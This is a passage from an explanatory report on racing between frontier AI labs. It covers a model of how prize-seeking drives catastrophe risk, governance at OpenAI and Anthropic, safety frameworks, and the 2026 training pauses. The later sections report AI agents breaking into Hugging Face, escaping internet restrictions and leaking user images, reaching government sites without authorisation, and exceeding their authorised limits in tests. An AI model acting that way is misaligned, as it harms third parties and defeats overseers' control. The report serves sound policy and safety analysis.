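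The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts one third of the danger behaves like a lab that counts all of it but gains three times as much from speed. The prize therefore adds 7.5% when labs ignore the harm to their rivals and only 2.5% when they count it. Either force alone would support little research, and both are needed to keep labs at 50%. The prize's contribution therefore can't be given as a single percentage, though 91% is the right figure for the practical question of what would happen if the contest ended and nothing else changed.

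The result also depends on the assumed level of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Delay then prevents less harm, so a month of delay is worth only 1.7% at a research share of 50%. Impatience and the externality still contribute 0.75%, which leaves only about 1% for the prize. The prize accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, or 44% on average.

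At still lower levels of risk, the prize isn't needed to explain the race. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, a month of delay is worth less than 0.75%, so impatience and the externality alone would push labs past a 50% research share. With a 5% chance, for example, a month of delay is worth 0.31%. A common rule would still slow the labs somewhat, since 0.31% is more than 0.25%, but persuading them to ignore the prize would not bring their research share below 50%.

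### Where the calibration fails

The direction of Gan's results holds under many changes to the inputs. When he varies them one at a time, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap. With a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap on average over the two orders of removal, only slightly more than the 65% in the main case.

If the full-speed takeoff period is under about 13 months, no value of k makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and waiting is worth less. With a nine-month period, V peaks at a research share of 16% and falls beyond it. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would then do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this period run from nine to 18 months, so the low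 end of that range rules out the 50% equilibrium.

The race persists when the takeoff is short, even though the assumption that labs would settle at 50% of compute for research fails. If k keeps its original value, labs in a nine- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is then 77% or 79%, and removing the contest still closes more than 90% of the gap.

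Gan's estimate of the value of waiting also depends on a number taken from another source. AI Futures Project suggested that the chance of catastrophe might fall from 75% to about 40% if the government capped each company's risk and outside experts assessed it. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and derives the speed of safety learning from it. A risk cap would probably do more than delay development, since it would also reward companies for choosing safer designs and monitoring their models closely. If some of the improvement came from those changes, a month of delay alone would be worth less than Gan assumes. The calibration also fails if the pause would leave the risk above about 49%.

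Another simplification is that each lab's research share is fixed, so labs in the model can't hurry through the early stages and slow down when the danger rises, or respond when a rival speeds up. AI Futures Project objects to constant limits on research compute for a related reason. Such limits add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the risk is higher and better AI can help with safety research. A rule that changed over time might achieve the same safety with less delay. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

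The assumed division of compute can at least be compared with companies' accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. In the companion paper, Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute. The model's 50% for capability research may therefore be low, but its 5% for safety looks reasonable. A higher research share would change the results only slightly. If racing labs put 75% of their compute into research, the chance of catastrophe would be 79%, and removing the contest first would close 92% of the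 gap.

### What reform at every lab would change

The racing condition lets us compare reforms. Changing safety practices alters V, because it changes how much danger remains for a month of delay to remove. Changing a lab's aims alters the other side of the condition, which determines how much safety the lab demands before it will wait. The table shows the effect of several changes when all three labs make them.

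| Change at every lab | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 10% | 59% | 68% |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | 95% | 44% |
| Prize is worth a third as much to the labs | 8.4% | 49% |
| Labs count the danger to their rivals | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs stop valuing the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
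| Labs do both | 0.06% | 6% |

More safety research makes the labs race harder. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, it learns about safety 1.6 times as fast. That leaves less danger for a month of delay to remove, but the labs still won't wait unless a month would remove 8.3%. So they raise their research share to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. If research had stayed at 50%, the model's equations would give about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. Under a common rule, the same safety share would leave a risk of 4.1%.

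Better methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%, but because the labs would speed up, it would fall only to 66%. For larger improvements, the faster pace cancels up to about a third of the gain.

The model probably overstates how much real labs would speed up, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. A company in that position would lose a lot of money if it moved all its customers' compute into research. If labs couldn't afford to speed up, they would keep more of the benefit of better safety work.

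Even with the faster race, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 44%, slightly below the 47% under the best common rule with a 12-month limit. Better practice can therefore matter as much as a modest slowdown, although nobody knows how to double that productivity on demand. The timing of safety work also matters. In the single-lab paper, Gan holds capability research at 50% and takes the extra safety compute from customers. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the risk to 57.7%. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety research and reducing it later lowers the risk to 51.0%, with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage.

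Changes in aims have larger effects. If all three labs stopped valuing the prize, the term k(N − 1)p would vanish and the labs would take 55 months instead of 18, even with all three still in existence and no rule binding them. If they also counted the danger to one another, they would choose exactly the pace of the common rule. Valuing the prize a third as much would also help, lowering p from one half to one quarter and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. These figures assume that every lab changes. If only one of the three slowed to the common rule's pace, the risk would still be 57%.

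At the lower level of danger, where full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, labs would reduce the risk more by counting the harm they do to one another than by giving up the prize. Labs that stopped valuing the prize would reduce the risk to about 10%, while labs that kept competing for it but counted the danger to their rivals would reduce it to about 8%. In this case, a reform aimed only at commercial ambition would miss the larger part of the problem.

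Labs could also keep their full interest in the prize and give more weight to people outside the industry. Gan doesn't consider this case, but the racing condition can be used to estimate how much weight they would need to give. To choose the common rule's pace, a lab would have to treat a catastrophe as about 33 times as bad as its own loss, since 8.3% is about 33 times 0.25%. For a company worth $1.2 trillion, everyone else's losses would have to count for about $38 trillion. A permanent loss of human control over AI would presumably be a far larger loss, so a lab could discount other people's losses heavily and still slow down. This estimate leaves out the benefits the public would lose if useful AI arrived later, which a lab that cared about the public would also count.

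A lab's beliefs can matter as much as its aims. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but every lab believes it is 25%. A month of delay then seems worth only 1.7%, and even a weak contest for the prize keeps research at 50% of compute. By Gan's figures, removing that contest would lower research to about 5% of compute and the true risk to about 40%, compared with 12% if the labs had also understood the danger. Correcting their beliefs while leaving the contest in place would reduce the true risk by more than that, to between 12% and 33%. Honest internal risk assessment could therefore slow a race, provided the labs have been underestimating the danger and act on what they learn.

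Labs may not stop valuing the prize. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its share offering, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not pace development on its own. A company that has told prospective shareholders this would find it hard to stop competing for the lead.

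## Ownership, boards and staff as a check on competitive pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave some power over the company to people with no financial stake in it, so that someone could put safety ahead of winning. Both companies still compete hard for the lead. The history of these arrangements helps explain why, and shows where they might still matter.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board and profit cap

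OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners to pay. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment but that the nonprofit controlled. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to make profits for shareholders.

OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap shrinks the prize for winning, and that prize is the main source of haste in Gan's model of the race. But with a cap this high, investors gain from each extra dollar of profit, just as they would in any other company, until the company is enormously successful. The cap also doesn't reduce the other rewards people compete for, such as influence and being first.

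In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the campaign to bring him back, which involved Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

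The board had the legal right to refuse, but it might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff while its former employees continued the same work at Microsoft. This was an imperfect test of whether a board can slow a race, because the directors didn't say they had acted to stop a dangerous model. More of the staff might have supported them if they had said so.

Investors then pressed OpenAI to become a more conventional company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese firm SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control.

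OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. At the time, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the business, and Microsoft owned about 27%. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on their profits. The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, so it could stop a project by replacing them. However, nearly all of the foundation's own directors also sat on the business's board when the structure took effect, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves. If the foundation did overrule the business, the staff could threaten to leave again.

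### Public benefit status

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* illustrates the difference with an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than the company's advisers thought it was worth, the directors' duty to shareholders left them little choice but to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

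Public benefit corporation status protects directors who choose restraint, but it rarely forces them to show any. The company decides what its public purpose is and how to measure progress towards it. If the directors neglect that purpose, shareholders can sue them but the public can't. Unless the company's charter requires a larger majority, the board and holders of a majority of the voting shares can drop the status. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had given up the status by May 2024.

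### Anthropic's trust and its founders

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel told them it could not, according to TIME. Earlier in 2023, Anthropic had created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust appoints directors, but the seven founders now hold powers alongside it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares that separate control from profit.

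| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company run by the founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

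The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share. Four founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes, no matter how many shares the public buys.

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board may depend on the founders' consent. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four of the seven directors as the trust's appointees. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of an Associated Press report, the trust nominates one of those four, and nobody can take or lose that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei,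 a founder and Anthropic's president, will sit on it. If the summary is right and the founders do control the committee, the trust can fill only three seats against their wishes, one short of a majority.

In a dispute over a dangerous model, the trust couldn't halt a release itself or directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to act through the board, and if the founders objected, it would need the vote of at least one director whom it could not replace alone.

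All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can also dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its rights. Because any one founder can block a dissolution, the trust is safest when the founders disagree, but a threat from a rival could easily unite them.

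The trust's influence will grow if enough founders leave, because their special voting share eventually expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. One of the trustees is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US central bank, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026.

### Safety committees and protection for staff

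Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such a committee can question managers and demand evidence, but the full board can usually overrule it unless the company's rules give the committee a veto.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power. Under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general in 2025, it can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business when the new structure began. But a power over releases doesn't cover every danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. The committee also depends on managers to tell it what the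 models can do.

Employees often know about a problem before directors do, but they may have reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Since January 2026, a California law has barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections can't themselves stop a release, and they help only if the warning reaches someone with the power and will to act.

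The law also can't protect employees from a fall in the value of their shares. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. A 4% fall in the share price would cost the whole group about $9 billion.

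The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make personal gain less of a motive. They still have an interest in a high share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support.

### How competition enters from outside

None of these voting rules reduces the cost of building a frontier model. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. NPR reports that the company's share offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, and that a private sale brought in $26 billion more.

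Much of Anthropic's future spending on computing power is already fixed. An earlier draft of the filing listed about $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, those contracts would cost $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company has enough cash to delay a model by a few months. A slowdown of several years would be much harder, because the bills would continue even if customers left.

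Some of the companies that sell Anthropic computing power are also its investors. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $110 billion with each of them whether or not it uses the capacity. Investors without votes can still push a company towards growth through contracts that it can pay for only by growing.

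Customers can switch faster than investors can. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 32%. The change is large, though the figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and may be biased in its favor.

That mobility can affect safety policy directly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, gives the example of zero data retention, an option under which an AI company keeps no record of a customer's prompts and answers. Such records can help a company detect misuse, but many businesses don't want it to keep them. Anthropic decided to drop the option but then kept it, which Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure.

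Staff can also move between labs, although this doesn't always favour the less careful lab. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it recruit him, but his move did nothing to slow OpenAI.

A stock market listing adds further pressure. Legal experts told NPR that concern about the share price could influence decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company warned in its prospectus that its public purpose may cost them money. They may accept the risk or doubt that Anthropic will ever act on the warning. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off going public this year while it continues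 its safety work.

### Anthropic's rise and the resignations of 2026

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021, as Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) recounts. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

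Zarkesh thinks his former colleagues are sincere and doesn't accuse them of greed. But he thinks people who trust their own lab more than its rivals find each compromise easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of those rivals, since the case for racing weakens if the rivals are responsible too. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, their enmity can be high even though their aims are generous.

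Jacob Coxon made a similar criticism when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He moved to Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, but concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people.

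Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which prints Coxon's posts in Turkish, quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the danger. He said people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. But he thought no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human abilities without government action or a coordinated slowdown, as Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays.

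Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Joe Benton (Jon in some reports) left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less careful people will take their company's place if it stops, and they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

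Benton was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their capabilities were growing, report accidents and near misses, and submit to outside assessment. He doubted that the public would support restraint while it could not see what was happening inside the labs.

An earlier departure fits the same pattern, though it is weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore complains in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma gave almost no specifics.

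People who resign in protest aren't a fair sample of a company with 5,300 employees, and Benton wrote partly in response to Coxon. Their accounts are more persuasive because Hubinger, who stayed, broadly agreed. Zarkesh, Coxon and Benton also all describe people at Anthropic whose good intentions did not stop them from racing.

### Whether competition weeds out careful labs

These cases suggest a general argument about selection. A lab that stops competing earns less and attracts less investment. It can afford fewer computers and loses ambitious staff to its rivals, so its models fall behind. After several years, the labs at the frontier are the ones that kept competing, whatever their founders originally wanted. If this is right, reforming one lab's aims mainly changes which lab leads.

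OpenAI's history supports part of the argument, since it removed its profit cap while seeking huge amounts of capital. Anthropic promoted safety and still took business from OpenAI, which suggests that a reputation for safety can be good for business. But Anthropic never stopped trying to win, so its success doesn't show that a lab can stop and remain at the frontier. No leading lab has tried this, so nobody has observed the full sequence the argument describes.

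The usual reply is that a lab can compete hard most of the time and use its unusual control rights at a few decisive moments, such as when a model looks too dangerous to release. A simple calculation supports this by showing that permanent restraint eventually sets a lab back much more than a single pause. Suppose two labs have equal budgets and one doubles its budget every year. If the other grows by only 80% a year because it turns away some business, it will have 59% of its rival's budget after five years and 35% after ten. If it instead gives up three months of growth once and otherwise keeps pace, it will have 84% of its rival's budget, and that share won't fall further.

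Anthropic has made at least one decision of that kind. In early 2026 it opposed the US military's use of its models for surveillance, and the administration threatened to label it a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the label could be devastating for its revenue. Zarkesh also credits the company with delaying its next major training run and moving many capability researchers to safety work. The military dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders would risk losing money, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up the lead, because opposing the military didn't require them to slow their research.

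OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests the opposite. The board used its power at what it considered a decisive moment, and the decision lasted five days. The important difference is that OpenAI's directors opposed a chief executive whom the staff supported, whereas Anthropic's own leaders made the decisions that Zarkesh praises. Founders who want to delay a model can use their votes to resist impatient shareholders, but a trust that wants to delay it against the founders' wishes is in a much weaker position. No outside body is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model over the objections of the people running the lab.

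The reply also assumes that people willing to use the power will still be at the company when it is needed. Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh have all left Anthropic. If the employees most worried about racing keep leaving, selection will favor racing inside the company as well as between companies. Coxon urged researchers at the labs to use their position to demand different conditions. They may have more power to do so than any trustee, as OpenAI's staff showed when they brought Altman back.

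## Safety commitments and pauses made by one developer

A board or trust can stop a dangerous model only if people willing to stop it hold enough votes at the time. A company can partly decide in advance how to handle such a model by publishing a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models. Anthropic's framework included a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, but Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 because of what its rivals might do. Over the following ten months, both Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted their own work anyway.

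### How a safety framework works

The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for it. It also describes the safeguards such a model needs and what the company will do if they aren't in place.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies a set of protections called ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

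OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it increases existing risks and Critical if it creates new ones. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, a High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. The earlier deadline matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after a company body approves a written case that it is safe enough.

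Testing is often the weakest part of a safety commitment. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can automate AI research, and in February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

A model now crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test measures only the overall pace. If AI greatly speeds up research while other obstacles slow it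 by as much, the model hasn't crossed the threshold. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI researchers without triggering the strictest part of its policy.

Whether a safety framework can slow a company down depends on what the company does when a safeguard is missing. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under version 3.4, it instead publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the benefits justify those risks.

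If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on rivals posing similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a veto in the cases where competition matters most. However, Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals is important enough to require that approval.

### Duties that depend on rivals

All three companies have made some of their safety commitments depend on what other developers do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably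 means more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind included a broader clause in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic lists the situations in which it accepts an extra duty. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

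| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
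| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival's safeguards are weak or unknown. In such a race, Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing when a pause would make its models safer.

OpenAI therefore has a duty to delay unless it has evidence to relax it, whereas Anthropic takes on that duty only if it has evidence for doing so. This difference matters when companies know little about each other. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Anthropic would probably also struggle to find strong evidence about every competitor. Still, OpenAI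 judges whether it has met its own conditions, so its duty may be less firm than it looks.

Anthropic's first commitment resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading developer can be only as careful as its lead allows. Real leads have usually lasted only weeks, so Anthropic has promised to delay mainly when competition would put little pressure on it to hurry.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. If two companies followed the clause strictly, they couldn't both lower their standards in response to each other, since each would have to remain more protective than the rival it was responding to. But a third company with weak safeguards could lead both to lower their standards almost to its own level.

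In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and loosened parts of it well before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running, an early form of autonomy. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

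Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes. For example, it said that testing every three months had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It kept the central promise throughout, which applied regardless of what other developers did.

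Anthropic ended that promise with version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one lab paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation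 it feared had not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Many also expected the company to keep making some effort, but to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. He asks why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic is right that one lab's pause can't make the whole industry safe, but it is less clear that a pause would make the world more dangerous. In Gan's main case and in the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, one lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, even if that lab loses the race. A pause would do harm only if the remaining labs were much less careful than the one that stopped and didn't use the extra time on safety, or if the pausing lab lost a great deal of safety research that nobody else would do.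 Either is possible, but Anthropic's argument depends on a prediction that they would happen.

The new policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it chooses. The company made this explicit in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification. Outsiders could tell from the earlier pledge when Anthropic would stop, but now they have to rely on its managers' judgment.

### What stopped in 2026

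In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was improving so quickly that people might lose control of it, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued a day earlier for leaving the rules to democratic governments rather than to companies acting alone. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine. Anthropic didn't announce a pause with that warning, but both it and OpenAI stopped some work within about two months.

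| 2026 | Company | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| August | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by Claude models during tests | Some training of unreleased models, and work on new product features | Several weeks |
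| September | OpenAI | An agent's escape from internet restrictions, and other incidents | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear |
| September | OpenAI | Concerns raised in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Newer version released in November |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

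OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) adds that OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test systems and limited their network access. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the largest run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

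Anthropic disclosed its summer pause at the end of August. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers safety work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Using such criteria to end a pause is better than setting a fixed date, provided nobody weakens them to get people back sooner.

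OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents. In one, an agent doing a search task in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Agents also gained unauthorised access to government websites. It was still unclear whether the pause had fully ended when OpenAI discussed it at the end of November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, but it could have trained the model before the pause.

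OpenAI's shelved release is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers found risks serious enough to stop the launch. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra and said that in tests it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released GPT-6.2 in November, so customers waited at most two months for a replacement.

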